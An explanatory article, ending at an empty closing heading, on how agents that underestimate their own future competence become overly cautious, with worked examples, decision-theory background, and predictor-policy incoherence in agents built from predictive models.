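# Agents that underestimate their own future competence: effects on caution and how to detect it

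## What does it mean for an agent to underestimate its future self?

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Most goals take more than one action to reach, so to choose its next action well, an agent needs some idea of how well it will act later. An agent underestimates its future self when it expects to act less well than it actually would, and it then turns down plans that it would have carried out well. Since the 1950s, economists have written about people who distrust their later selves. The problem also applies to artificial agents, because their designers build in some assumption about the agent's later behaviour, often without noticing.

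Suppose a software agent maintains a program with a recurring fault. It can apply a workaround today, worth 4 points for certain, or start rewriting the faulty part, worth 10 points if the later steps (writing the new code, testing it and moving users across) succeed and nothing if they fail. The agent would in fact succeed at the rewrite 70% of the time, but it expects to succeed only 30% of the time. The rewrite is worth 7 points on average, but the agent estimates its value at 3 points and applies the workaround. The agent may understand the program, the users and the points perfectly and still make this mistake, because the mistake is only about what it will do itself after today.

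### Policy, continuation, value and self-model

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Write π for the policy that the agent will really follow, s for a situation and a for an action. The *continuation* is everything the agent does after the present choice: in the example, all the writing, testing and moving. A *reward* is a number for how good the immediate result of an action is, and *value* is the total reward expected from a situation or action, given a continuation. The value of an action is then the reward now plus the value of what follows:

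Q(s, a; π) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′; π)

Here s′ is the situation that the action leads to, V(s′; π) is the value of being there if every later choice follows π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the action could lead to several situations, the value is averaged over them. With γ set to 1, starting the rewrite earns nothing immediately and leads to a situation worth 7. That 7 reflects the agent's *competence*, which is how much value its actual later behaviour achieves in this kind of situation.

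The usual formula looks slightly different. Xiang and Gershman, in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, use it to model why people practise skills:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The "max" picks the highest value among all the next actions a′, and the formula repeats this at every later step. The formula therefore assumes that the agent's later self will always choose the best action, which is the most generous assumption possible about that self.

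An agent's *self-model* is its prediction of the policy it will follow later, whether explicit or implied by its method. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions with a self-model and their observations with an environment model. The simplest of these agents looks one step ahead. For each available action, it adds the reward to the value of a future in which the self-model picks every later action, and it takes the action with the highest total. If m is the self-model and π is the policy the agent will actually follow, the agent maximizes Q(s, a; m) in place of its true objective, Q(s, a; π).

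The *underestimation gap* is the difference between the two:

G(s, a) = Q(s, a; π) − Q(s, a; m) = γ [V(s′; π) − V(s′; m)]

The immediate reward is the same on both sides and cancels, so the error is entirely in the continuation. The error is 7 − 3 = 4 points for the rewrite and zero for the workaround, because nothing the agent does later affects the workaround's payoff. This difference pushes the agent towards *caution*, which means choosing an option whose payoff depends less on what the agent does later.

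Each option has its own gap, so the same agent may have a positive gap on rewrites and a negative gap (overconfidence) on negotiations with suppliers. The gap measures a difference in value, not how accurately the agent predicts its own actions. An agent that expects to test its code with one tool but uses another that works equally well has mispredicted its actions, but its gap is zero.

### Why an agent needs a self-model at all

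An agent may need to predict its own later choices to decide what to do now, even though it can seem odd to predict choices it could simply make. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher White imagines a friend who comes into money and announces that he will probably gamble it away, as if this were not for him to decide. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that, in Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Someone deciding whether to get out of bed gains nothing from estimating that they will probably stay there, since they can prove the estimate wrong by getting up. White accepts this, but points out that it applies only to the choice now under deliberation, not to predictions about later choices that bear on it. The software agent still has reason to predict how next week's testing will go, because it cannot make the testing go well just by deciding today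 that it will.

An agent could avoid predicting its own behavior by working out the best action for every situation it might reach and then taking those actions. Meulemans and colleagues define an ideal agent that does this and ignores its self-model when it plans. This requires planning over an infinite horizon, which no real agent can do except in small problems. In larger problems, an agent has to substitute something for the part it can't compute.

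When an agent stops planning before the end of a task, the value it assigns to the stopping point is often a self-model, though nobody calls it that. A chess program, for example, searches some moves ahead, stops, and assigns a number to the position it has reached. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) treats such numbers as the general way a limited agent handles a decision tree too deep to analyse. The agent cuts off the branches and puts a "subjective evaluation" at each cut. In chess, that number estimates how the rest of the game will go, including the program's own moves. If the number came from the games of a weaker player, it would undervalue positions that only strong play can win.

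Hammond also explains why such evaluations might be too low. As events rule out possibilities, the agent can use the freed resources to analyze the remaining ones in more detail, so it will typically make later decisions with a richer model than it has today. An evaluation misses this improvement if it assumes the later self will use today's coarse model.

Other methods make the self-model explicit. The MuZero family of game-playing programs learns a policy by predicting which action a few steps of planning would select. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent, replaces planning entirely with a self-model used alongside an environment model. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this arguably describes people too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. In an agent built from a model that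 predicts human behaviour, its forecast of its own actions may describe somebody else's, a mismatch called predictor-policy incoherence.

Game theorists answer the same question by assumption. In several of their definitions of a stable set of strategies, each player allows for small random mistakes, or "trembles". *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) explains that in extensive-form trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, players assume that everyone, including themselves, may tremble in future moves. In quasi-perfect equilibrium, players assume that only their opponents will, even if they have already trembled themselves. An agent with a real record of success and failure needs an estimate of how often it errs, which neither assumption provides.

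### Four things that look like the same error

Someone who watches the software agent apply the workaround cannot tell from the choice alone why it did so.

It may be pessimistic about the world. Perhaps it thinks that users will reject any new version, however good. Let w be the real world and b the world as the agent believes it to be. The agent's total error about an action then splits in two:

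Q(a; π, w) − Q(a; m, b) = [Q(a; π, w) − Q(a; m, w)] + [Q(a; m, w) − Q(a; m, b)]

Only the policy changes in the first bracket, which is the underestimation gap, and only the world changes in the second. Swapping the actor roughly separates the two. If the agent also expects a colleague it knows to be excellent to fail at the rewrite, at least part of the problem is in the second bracket. The separation is less clean for the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe, which hold a single set of beliefs about a "universe" that contains both themselves and their surroundings. What they learn about their own actions can therefore change their view of the environment, and vice versa.

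Risk aversion is a preference for a surer payoff over a gamble of equal or higher average payoff when the chances are known, so it requires no false belief. In a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, one option pays $2,400 for certain. The other is a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. People tend to take the sure $2,400, even though they know the odds and the draw is worth $2,409 on average. Similarly, a software agent might know it will succeed 70% of the time and still prefer 4 certain points to an average of 7. Its gap is zero because its estimate of its own success is correct.

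The case is harder when the agent doesn't know its chances. The same entry describes the Maxmin rule, under which an agent with several candidate probabilities picks the option with the highest minimum expected payoff. Suppose the software agent thinks its chance of finishing the rewrite is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Under Maxmin it will act on the 30% figure and apply the workaround, behaving exactly as the underestimator does without believing that 30% is correct.

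The agent may also underestimate its present skill, but it can judge its present skill correctly and still underestimate how much it will improve. Xiang and Gershman showed this by simulating agents that start at skill level 10 on a scale from 1 to 100 and choose tasks and effort over 50 steps. Practice raises skill, most of all on tasks close to the agent's current level. One version, called the "fixed mindset" model, starts with an exact estimate of its skill but plans as if that skill will never change. It repeats the same choice throughout and improves little, while the version that expects to improve gains skill quickly. Skill grew by the same rule in both versions, so the difference comes from their forecasts. The simulations don't show how often real learners think this way.

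Finally, the agent's low estimate of itself may be accurate. White describes someone who would like to ring their mother on Mother's Day but knows from past calls that they will probably say something cruel. Calling and being kind would be best, but calling and being cruel would be worse than not calling. White argues that if the forecast is accurate, not calling is arguably the right thing to do. Likewise, if the software agent really would finish only 30% of its rewrites, then 3 points is the correct estimate of a rewrite's value and the workaround is the correct choice. The decision alone doesn't distinguish this agent from the one that would succeed 70% of the time, because they differ in what they would do after starting, and an agent that never starts produces no evidence about that.

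### Strotz, Ulysses and the distrusted later self

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) is the classic treatment of self-distrust. Strotz imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each date a weight that depends on how far off it is. The person will generally abandon the plan that looks best today, even if nothing unexpected happens. The only exception is when the person discounts at a constant rate, so that a date t years away gets the weight k to the power t. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same whether the person is choosing in 1956 or in 1957.

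Strotz wrote that a person who keeps breaking plans "may learn to distrust his future behaviour". Such a person can respond in two ways. *Precommitment* means removing or penalizing later options. For example, Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. *Consistent planning* means choosing the best of the plans one will actually follow.

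Sequential choice theory, which studies decisions made in a series, has since sorted choosers into three types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces them through Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and still sail home to Ithaca. A *naive* chooser assumes he can follow any path through the decision tree, so a naive Ulysses sails to the Sirens unbound, intending to continue home, but stays on their island for good. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want at each later point and treats the prediction as a fact about his situation, so a sophisticated Ulysses accepts the humiliation of having his crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser sticks, in suitable circumstances, to the plan that looked best at the start.

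Philosophers disagree about which of these policies is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory favors sophistication, on the ground that it makes little sense to act against one's present preferences for the sake of an old plan. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued that adopting a plan can itself change what it is rational to do later (their views are set out in the encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* entry, 2007). Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends another policy, "wise choice", for agents whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility. In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated.

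An agent that underestimates its future self plans around its predicted behavior, as a sophisticated agent does, but its prediction is too pessimistic. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) provides the closest formal model. Its agents overweight immediate costs by a factor b and plan as if the factor were b′. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal at low cost, an agent whose b′ is too high is too pessimistic about its later self, but its total cost is at most b′ times the minimum. If b′ is too low, the cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Pessimism is therefore the safer error in these tasks, but not necessarily when the aim is to collect rewards. There, even an agent that knows its bias exactly can end up with an exponentially small share of the available reward, while a naive agent, which is unaware of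 its bias, always gets at least 1/b of it.

In all of this work, the later self wants something different, or weighs things differently, from the self that makes the plan. The software agent's later self wants the same 10 points as its present self, which has misjudged only how skilled the later self will be. Precommitment therefore has nothing to protect against. Resoluteness is of limited help too, because resolving to begin the tests does not ensure that they will pass. A Ulysses who made this mistake would be unmoved by the song and able to steer safely home, but would have his crew tie him up and take the helm because he expected to hit the rocks.

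## How does a low self-estimate turn into caution, and what does it cost?

An agent that underestimates itself loses something only if the mistake changes what it does. The software agent undervalued the rewrite by 4 points, which was enough to reverse its choice. If the workaround had been worth 2 points instead of 4, the agent would have started the rewrite anyway (3 points against 2) and lost nothing.

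### The loss from one choice

Let a* be the action that is really best, given how the agent will behave afterwards, and let a′ be the action it picks. The loss is the difference in their true values:

Loss = Q(s, a*; π) − Q(s, a′; π)

The true value of any action is the agent's estimate plus the underestimation gap. Substituting this for both actions gives:

Loss = [Q(s, a*; m) − Q(s, a′; m)] + G(s, a*) − G(s, a′)

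The agent picked a′ because a′ had the highest estimate, so the bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it leaves an upper limit:

Loss ≤ G(s, a*) − G(s, a′)

For the software agent, the limit is 4 − 0 = 4 points. The actual loss is 7 − 4 = 3 points, and the remaining point is the margin by which the agent preferred the workaround. The loss comes closest to the limit when the agent rates the two options almost equally and picks the worse one.

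An agent's low estimate of its future competence changes its choice only if it undervalues some options more than others. Suppose the agent is choosing between two rewrites worth 7 and 6 points, and it values them at 3 and 2. It still picks the better one because it undervalues both by 4 points. But if it can also choose the 4-point workaround, which needs no later skill and so isn't undervalued, it picks that and gets 4 points instead of 7. This is why the harm usually takes the form of caution.

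### A project of n steps

Suppose a sure option is worth 0.5, and a project is worth 1 if all n of its steps succeed and 0 otherwise. The agent loses the sure option once it starts the project. It succeeds at each step with probability 0.95 but believes the probability is 0.90. The *break-even chance*, the chance of success at which attempting a task and declining it are equally good, is 0.5.

| Steps | True chance | Believed chance | Gap | Agent's choice | Loss |
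|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.735 | 0.531 | 0.204 | accepts, rightly | 0 |
| 7 | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.220 | refuses, wrongly | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.349 | 0.250 | refuses, wrongly | 0.099 |
| 13 | 0.513 | 0.254 | 0.259 | refuses, wrongly | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.488 | 0.229 | 0.259 | refuses, rightly | 0 |

The agent wrongly refuses every project of 7 to 13 steps. It loses the most at 7 steps, just beyond the longest project it would accept, where it takes a sure 0.5 points instead of an expected 0.698. The gap between its estimated and actual chance of success keeps growing up to 13 steps, but the loss shrinks to almost nothing because the project becomes barely better than the sure option. An agent offered one project of each length from 7 to 13 would collect 3.5 points instead of about 4.2 on average.

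A difference of five percentage points has this much effect because the chances multiply. The true chance is about 5.6% higher than the believed one after one step, but about twice as high after 13. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general relation. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

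H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, this comes to 13.5 steps in reality and 6.6 by the agent's own estimate. When errors are rare, H is almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so an agent that believes it errs twice as often as it does will think it can handle tasks only about half as long. For very reliable agents, even a small absolute misjudgement has this effect. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but believes it errs on 2% will wrongly refuse every project from 35 to 68 steps long.

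The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption does not hold for language models. They gave each model a list of words with assigned numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. An agent with falling accuracy would overestimate itself if it extrapolated from its first step.

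The second assumption can produce underestimation. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt, then finds and repairs half of its errors before they do any harm. Its effective success rate is 95% per step. If it forecasts from its first attempts alone, it will refuse the projects in the table.

The calculation also changes if the agent can quit partway and still take the sure option. Suppose it is made to start. After the first step of a 7-step project, it estimates its chance of completing the remaining six at 0.531 and continues. After the first step of an 8-step project, it estimates its chance of completing the remaining seven at 0.478 and quits for the sure 0.5. Starting the 8-step project would be worth 0.663 if the agent kept going, but is worth only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 because it would quit. Given that it would quit, the agent is right not to start. The loss inequality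 doesn't capture this loss because it takes the agent's actual continuation as given, including any later mistakes of the same kind.

### Self-doubt as a shorter horizon

A model can also represent self-doubt as a single number applied at every step. Li and Radulescu (2024), in *Dynamic self-efficacy as a computational mechanism of mania emergence*, use a weight w for the agent's belief that it will manage to pick the best action next time. ("Self-efficacy" is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for belief in one's capacity to carry out the actions that a goal requires.) After each action, their learning program moves its estimate of that action's value towards this target:

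r + γ · w · max Q(s′, a′)

With w = 1, this is the usual formula. With a lower w, the agent behaves like a fully confident agent whose discount factor is γw, because γ and w multiply the same term. A reward n steps away is then weighted by (γw)ⁿ instead of γⁿ.

An agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a common measure of how far ahead it looks. It equals the discounted value of receiving one point at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. If w = 0.95, the combined factor γw is 0.9405 and the horizon drops to 1/0.0595, or about 17 steps. The weight on a reward 50 steps away falls from 61% to less than 5%.

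The horizon falls this far because it depends on the fraction of value lost at each step, which has risen from 1% to about 6%. The same doubt affects an already short-sighted agent less. With γ = 0.9, the horizon falls only from 10 steps to about 7. Self-doubt therefore harms agents built for long tasks most. The project example is nearly the same case, because the agent believes its chance per step is 0.90/0.95 times the true one, so w is about 0.947.

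An agent that underestimates its future competence looks impatient, since it prefers small rewards nearby to large ones far off. A payment that arrives by itself in 50 days should distinguish the two. Impatience reduces the payment's value, but self-doubt shouldn't, because the agent doesn't have to do anything more to receive it. Li and Radulescu's formula doesn't capture this difference, since it multiplies by w even when only one action is available.

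Li and Radulescu let w rise whenever things went better than expected in order to model mania, so their simulations cover growing confidence, not doubt. One simulation placed a reward of 1.5 in one corner of a grid and a reward of 4 in another, behind squares where the agent lost points. An agent with w fixed at 1 learned to head for either reward, while agents whose w grew tended to head for the larger one despite the lost points. This fits the idea that w controls how readily an agent will accept losses now for a benefit later. In a simpler grid, w grew even faster and reached its artificial limit, and the agent ended up circling far from the goal. The formula allows this because, with their γ of 0.9, any w above 1.11 makes γw greater than 1, and rewards then gain value with distance.

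### Why the agent keeps surprising itself

The agent in the project example could arrive at its figure of 0.90 by mispredicting its own policy, without any false belief about the world. Suppose it can do each step carefully, with a 95% chance of success, or quickly, with an 85% chance. It knows both figures but predicts that its later self will pick between the two methods at random, so it estimates a 90% chance of success. When it reaches a step, it compares the methods and picks the careful one, so it succeeds 95% of the time.

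The *policy improvement theorem* shows that this is no accident. Suppose that in every situation the agent takes the action with the highest value, assuming that the predicted policy m makes every later choice. Call the policy that results π. Then, in every situation s:

V(s; π) ≥ V(s; m)

The agent does at least as well as it predicted. It does strictly better in at least one situation unless m was already optimal (Scherrer, 2013, *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*).

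The proof takes only a few lines. In any situation, the action that m would take is one of the available actions, so the best action is worth at least as much:

V(s; m) ≤ r + γ V(s′; m)

Here r and s′ are the reward and next situation that follow from the agent's actual choice. The same inequality holds at s′, so V(s′; m) ≤ r′ + γ V(s″; m). Substituting this into the first line replaces one more predicted choice with an actual one. Repeating the substitution replaces all the predicted choices, and the right-hand side becomes V(s; π).

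The underestimation gap, G(s, a) = γ [V(s′; π) − V(s′; m)], therefore can't be negative for any action. An agent that plans this way never overestimates itself, as long as its model of the world is correct and it calculates values exactly. Otherwise, it may pick an action because it has overrated it, and then do worse than it predicted.

The size of the surprise also has an exact formula. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what m would have done, A(s, a; m) = Q(s, a; m) − V(s; m). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), which equates V(s; π) − V(s; m) with the expected sum of discounted advantages along the path the agent actually takes. In the 6-step project, choosing the careful method for the first step raises the agent's estimate from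 0.531 to 0.561, an advantage of about 0.03. Each later step adds between 0.03 and 0.04 on average, allowing for the chance that the project has already failed. The six amounts sum to 0.204, which is the gap in the table. When the agent refuses a 7-step project, it gets the 0.5 it expected, so the surprise is zero.

An agent could use its surprises by adopting π as its new self-model and choosing again. Repeating this is a standard algorithm called policy iteration. In each full round, the agent works out the value of its current policy in every situation, then switches to the action that is best in each situation according to those values. A policy's shortfall is the largest gap, in any situation, between its value and the best achievable value. Scherrer shows that each round multiplies the shortfall by at most γ.

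This guarantee is weak if γ is close to 1. Halving the shortfall takes up to 7 rounds with γ = 0.9 and up to 69 with γ = 0.99. Scherrer notes that policy iteration needs very few rounds in practice, and in the project example one is enough. Once the agent predicts that it will use the careful method, its self-estimate becomes 0.95 and it accepts every project up to 13 steps. This is harder for larger agents because a full round covers every possible situation, and they use a self-model to avoid that calculation.

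Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried an approximate version of a single round on language-model agents in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight possible actions, and a second model picked one to carry out. The agents made four attempts at each of 89 tasks, which they completed by typing commands into a terminal. The proposing model Qwen3.6-35B passed 47.5% of attempts by itself, 52.8% with four proposals per turn and 55.2% with eight. K2-Horizon-375B passed 73.3% by itself and 77.9% with four proposals, but 76.7% with eight.

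These agents would underestimate themselves if they judged their ability by the unaided record. Suppose tasks like these are worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 50%. An agent that expected to perform like the unaided Qwen model would decline them, although with eight proposals per turn it would pass about 55%. However, the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain from comparing its own options, because the models that picked among the proposals were stronger than the ones that made them. The improvement also took between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many tokens, the units of text that such models produce.

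Bhandari and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition is enough for improvement. The chosen actions only have to be better on average over the situations that the improved agent actually reaches, not in every situation. An agent that sometimes chooses badly can therefore still beat its own forecast overall.

### Dangers that the agent could have escaped

A failed step in the project costs the agent only the reward it was hoping for. In other tasks, a later mistake can do damage, and an agent that expects such mistakes will keep away from situations that it could have handled. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, propose this as an explanation of anxious behaviour in people. Their agent values an action as if its next choice would be a mixture of the best and the worst available:

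Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ [w · max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) · min Q(s′, a′)]

If an action can lead to several situations, the formula averages the bracket over them. The agent always takes the action with the highest value by this formula, so its belief that it will sometimes choose the worst one is false. When only one action is available, the best and worst actions are the same, so w has no effect.

With w = 1, a danger that the agent can avoid does not affect the value of the situations leading up to it. Someone who will wait for the lights has no reason to stay indoors because of a busy road. With a lower w, the danger reduces the value of those earlier situations too. A situation that offers a choice between gaining 10 and losing 10 is worth 10 if w = 1, 0 if w = 0.5 and −10 if w = 0. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated an open grid with one square worth 10 and another worth −10. With w = 1, every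 square except the harmful one had a positive value. As w fell, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square, and the agent took longer detours around it. Similarly, in the cliff-walking task, a learning program that allows for its own later slips stays back from the edge.

The same formula reproduces several laboratory findings about anxious people. In one task, the player earns a point for each pump of a balloon and can cash out at any time, but loses everything if the balloon bursts. Like anxious people, the simulated agent cashed out earlier when w was lower. It knew the true chance of a burst, but cashed out early because it expected to miss the right moment to stop.

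It also refused to take losses it could have recovered. Suppose one route loses 70 points and then offers a choice between gaining 100 and losing 20, while the other route gives 10 for certain. An agent that will take the 100 gains 30 overall on the first route. If w = 0.5, it values the choice at 40 and the whole route at −30, so it takes the 10. This matters for long projects, because many begin with a loss that only good later work can make up for.

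If the model is right, pessimism of this kind should have no effect when there are no later choices to make. Zorowitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people collected points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time to decide to escape later, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. A general fear of loss should have made them flee earlier from both, so the result is evidence against that explanation. However, Zorowitz and colleagues point out that false beliefs about how the world responds can produce much the same behaviour in the model, so the result doesn't prove that people doubted their own later choices.

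Engineers sometimes build in this pessimism deliberately. In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) list the formula among the worst-case methods for making learning programs safer, as distinct from methods that penalize variable results or average the worst results. A designer who knows how the agent will really behave can use the formula as a safety margin, but if the agent itself believes the formula, it is mistaken about its own future behavior.

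Some agents follow a strict rule instead of making a trade-off. They must never enter a situation that they can't get out of safely, and which situations those are depends on the agent's policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set from the feasible set of a policy. The safe set contains every situation that currently breaks no safety limit. The feasible set contains the situations from which following the policy will never break one. A car heading for a wall is in the safe set until it hits the wall, but it leaves the feasible set as soon as its driver can no longer be relied on to stop in time.

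*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) computes this second set by starting with all the situations that are safe now and repeatedly removing any from which the policy's next action leads outside the remaining set, until there are no more to remove. An agent that uses its self-model m instead of its real policy π gets the set of situations from which it would recover if it acted as m predicts.

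Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and will brake at 8 metres per second squared if it has to, which stops it in 25 metres. If it expects to brake only half as hard, it calculates a stopping distance of 50 metres and treats a collision with an obstacle 30 metres ahead as unavoidable. The error also slows the car in ordinary driving. On a road where it can see 40 metres ahead, it could safely travel at 25 metres per second but keeps to about 18.

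According to *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the feasible set of any policy lies inside the largest set that some policy could keep safe. A poor self-model can therefore only shrink the agent's picture of what is possible. Suppose the agent scores 0 while it stays safe and −1 if it ever breaks a limit. If the self-model m stays safe from some situation, its value there is 0, the highest possible. The policy improvement theorem shows that an agent that chooses actions by this score, assuming it will follow m afterwards and using a correct model of a predictable world, does at least as well as m, so it stays safe from there too. The agent is therefore right about every situation it judges recoverable, and errs only by writing off others that it could have handled.

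An underestimate can make an agent avoid many situations it could handle. Suppose the agent that succeeds at 95% of steps but believes it succeeds at 90% enters a situation only if it estimates at least a 70% chance of getting back to safety. It could meet that threshold with a recovery of up to six steps, but it thinks its limit is three. On an open grid, 85 squares lie within six moves of a given square and only 25 within three, so the agent rules out 60 of the 85 squares it could safely use.

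The loss inequality also no longer applies under a strict rule. When the agent weighs options against each other, a small gap can cause only a small loss. But when it first rules out every option it judges unrecoverable, it never compares the excluded options. An estimate just below the 70% threshold excludes a route whether it is worth one point or a thousand.

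## Why do agents made from predictive models expect their later moves to be poor?

An agent can underestimate itself because of its training data. A *predictive model* is a program that learns from records of behaviour to forecast what comes next, as a language model does with human writing. Developers can turn one into an agent by having it predict what a successful player would do and then take that action. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues showed that such an agent can turn down good plans because the players in its data usually failed to complete them, even though the agent would succeed. They called this problem *predictor-policy incoherence*.

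### How a predictor becomes an agent

A developer can turn a predictive model into an agent by conditioning it on success. For example, the developer might train a model on many game records, each with a marker for "won" or "lost" followed by the moves in order. The model learns to predict each item from the items before it. To make it play, the developer writes the marker for "won", has the model predict a first move, plays that move, adds it to the record and repeats the process. The Decision Transformer (2021) works similarly, but uses an amount of reward in place of the marker.

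Let m be the policy of the players in the file, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Then Q(s, a; m) is the chance that those players win after taking action a. Bayes' rule gives the agent's policy π:

π(a | s) = m(a | s) × Q(s, a; m) / V(s; m)

If the players won more often than usual after taking an action, the agent takes that action more often than they did. To choose well, the agent would need Q(s, a; π), its own chance of winning after the action. The formula instead contains Q(s, a; m), the players' chance of winning after it, so the players' policy serves as the agent's self-model, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

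Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, trace the problem to whose later choices the model assumes. A conditioned model works out which action leads to success if the players in the data make the later choices, but a good agent needs to know which action leads to success if it makes them itself. A larger model or more data makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't correct this assumption.

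### The three-card game

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A sequence that starts with a diamond and includes a heart always loses.

Suppose every player in the file chose cards at random. After opening with a diamond, they won only if they played two more, which happened in a quarter of those games. After opening with a heart, they won half. They used each opening equally often, so diamond wins make up 1/8 of all games and heart wins 1/4. Two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, so the agent opens with a heart two thirds of the time.

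The agent would always win after opening with a diamond, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more, and a model conditioned on winning therefore predicts a diamond each time. The diamond opening is worth 1 to the agent but only 1/4 to the players in its data, so the underestimation gap is 3/4. The gap for the heart opening is zero, because no later card affects the result. Random players open with a diamond half the time and the agent only a third of the time, so the agent is more cautious than the players it learned from, despite being far more skilled.

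This pessimism affects only how often the agent opens with a diamond, so asking the model for a forecast would not expose it. With the marker set to "won", the model predicts a win after either opening, and it correctly predicts that two diamonds will follow the first.

Real data usually mixes players of different strengths, so each move is also evidence about who is playing. Suppose that 10% of the players are experts who always play three diamonds and the rest play at random. All the experts and half of the others open with a diamond, so a player who does so is an expert with probability 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The predicted chance of winning after that opening is 0.18 + 0.82 × 1/4, or about 0.39, still below the 0.5 for a heart. The predicted chance rises to about 0.65 after a second diamond. The model rates the diamond opening above the heart only if more than 20% of the players are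 experts. When weak players often make the same first move as strong ones, that move is mostly a sign of a weak player. The agent applies this inference to its own game, although the inference is correct for a stranger's game.

### Retraining on the agent's own games

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on games that the agent has played and then condition it on winning again. Let C(π) be the policy that results from conditioning a perfect predictor of π on success:

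C(π)(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a; π) / V(s; π)

Applying C to the random players gives Agent 1, applying it to Agent 1 gives Agent 2, and so on. Agent 1 opens with a diamond in 1/3 of its games and wins them all. It opens with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of those, so these wins also make up 1/3 of all its games. Since both openings produce the same number of wins, Agent 2 uses each half the time.

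| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Win rate | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 0.375 | 1.443 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.059 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.057 |
| Agent 3 | 2/3 | 0.833 | 0.044 |
| Agent 4 | 4/5 | 0.900 | 0.028 |

The last column uses Douglas and colleagues' measure of incoherence, which is how much conditioning on success would change a policy, added up over all situations:

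κ(π) = Σ D_KL( C(π)(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

D_KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities p are from the probabilities q. It is the average of ln(p/q), weighted by p. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and infinite if an action has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. The figures in the table exclude positions from which the player cannot win, because conditioning on a win is undefined there.

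A single round of retraining removes the underestimation in this game. Agent 2's model learned from Agent 1, which always won after a diamond, so it assigns the diamond opening its true value of 1. Agent 2 still opens with a heart half the time because conditioning adjusts the previous player's habits in proportion to their success. If Agent 2 always took the action with the highest predicted chance of winning, it would open with a diamond every time.

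Karwowski and Douglas found that when actions have predictable results, conditioning k times is equivalent to conditioning the original players once on winning k times in a row with the same moves. One random player in eight plays three diamonds and is certain to win k times. One in two opens with a heart and wins k times with probability (1/2)ᵏ. The odds that Agent k opens with a diamond rather than a heart are therefore 2ᵏ⁻² to 1, so each round of adjustment doubles them. If actions have random results, the two procedures can differ slightly. In one of their examples, an action has probability 25/61 after two rounds of conditioning and 7/17 after conditioning once on two wins.

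Longer plans need more rounds. Suppose the game had ten cards and only ten diamonds in a row guaranteed a win. Random players who opened with a diamond would complete that plan once in 512 attempts. Agent 1 would open with a diamond in about one game in 257, and the two openings would not be equally common until Agent 9.

### Does retraining always lead to the best policy?

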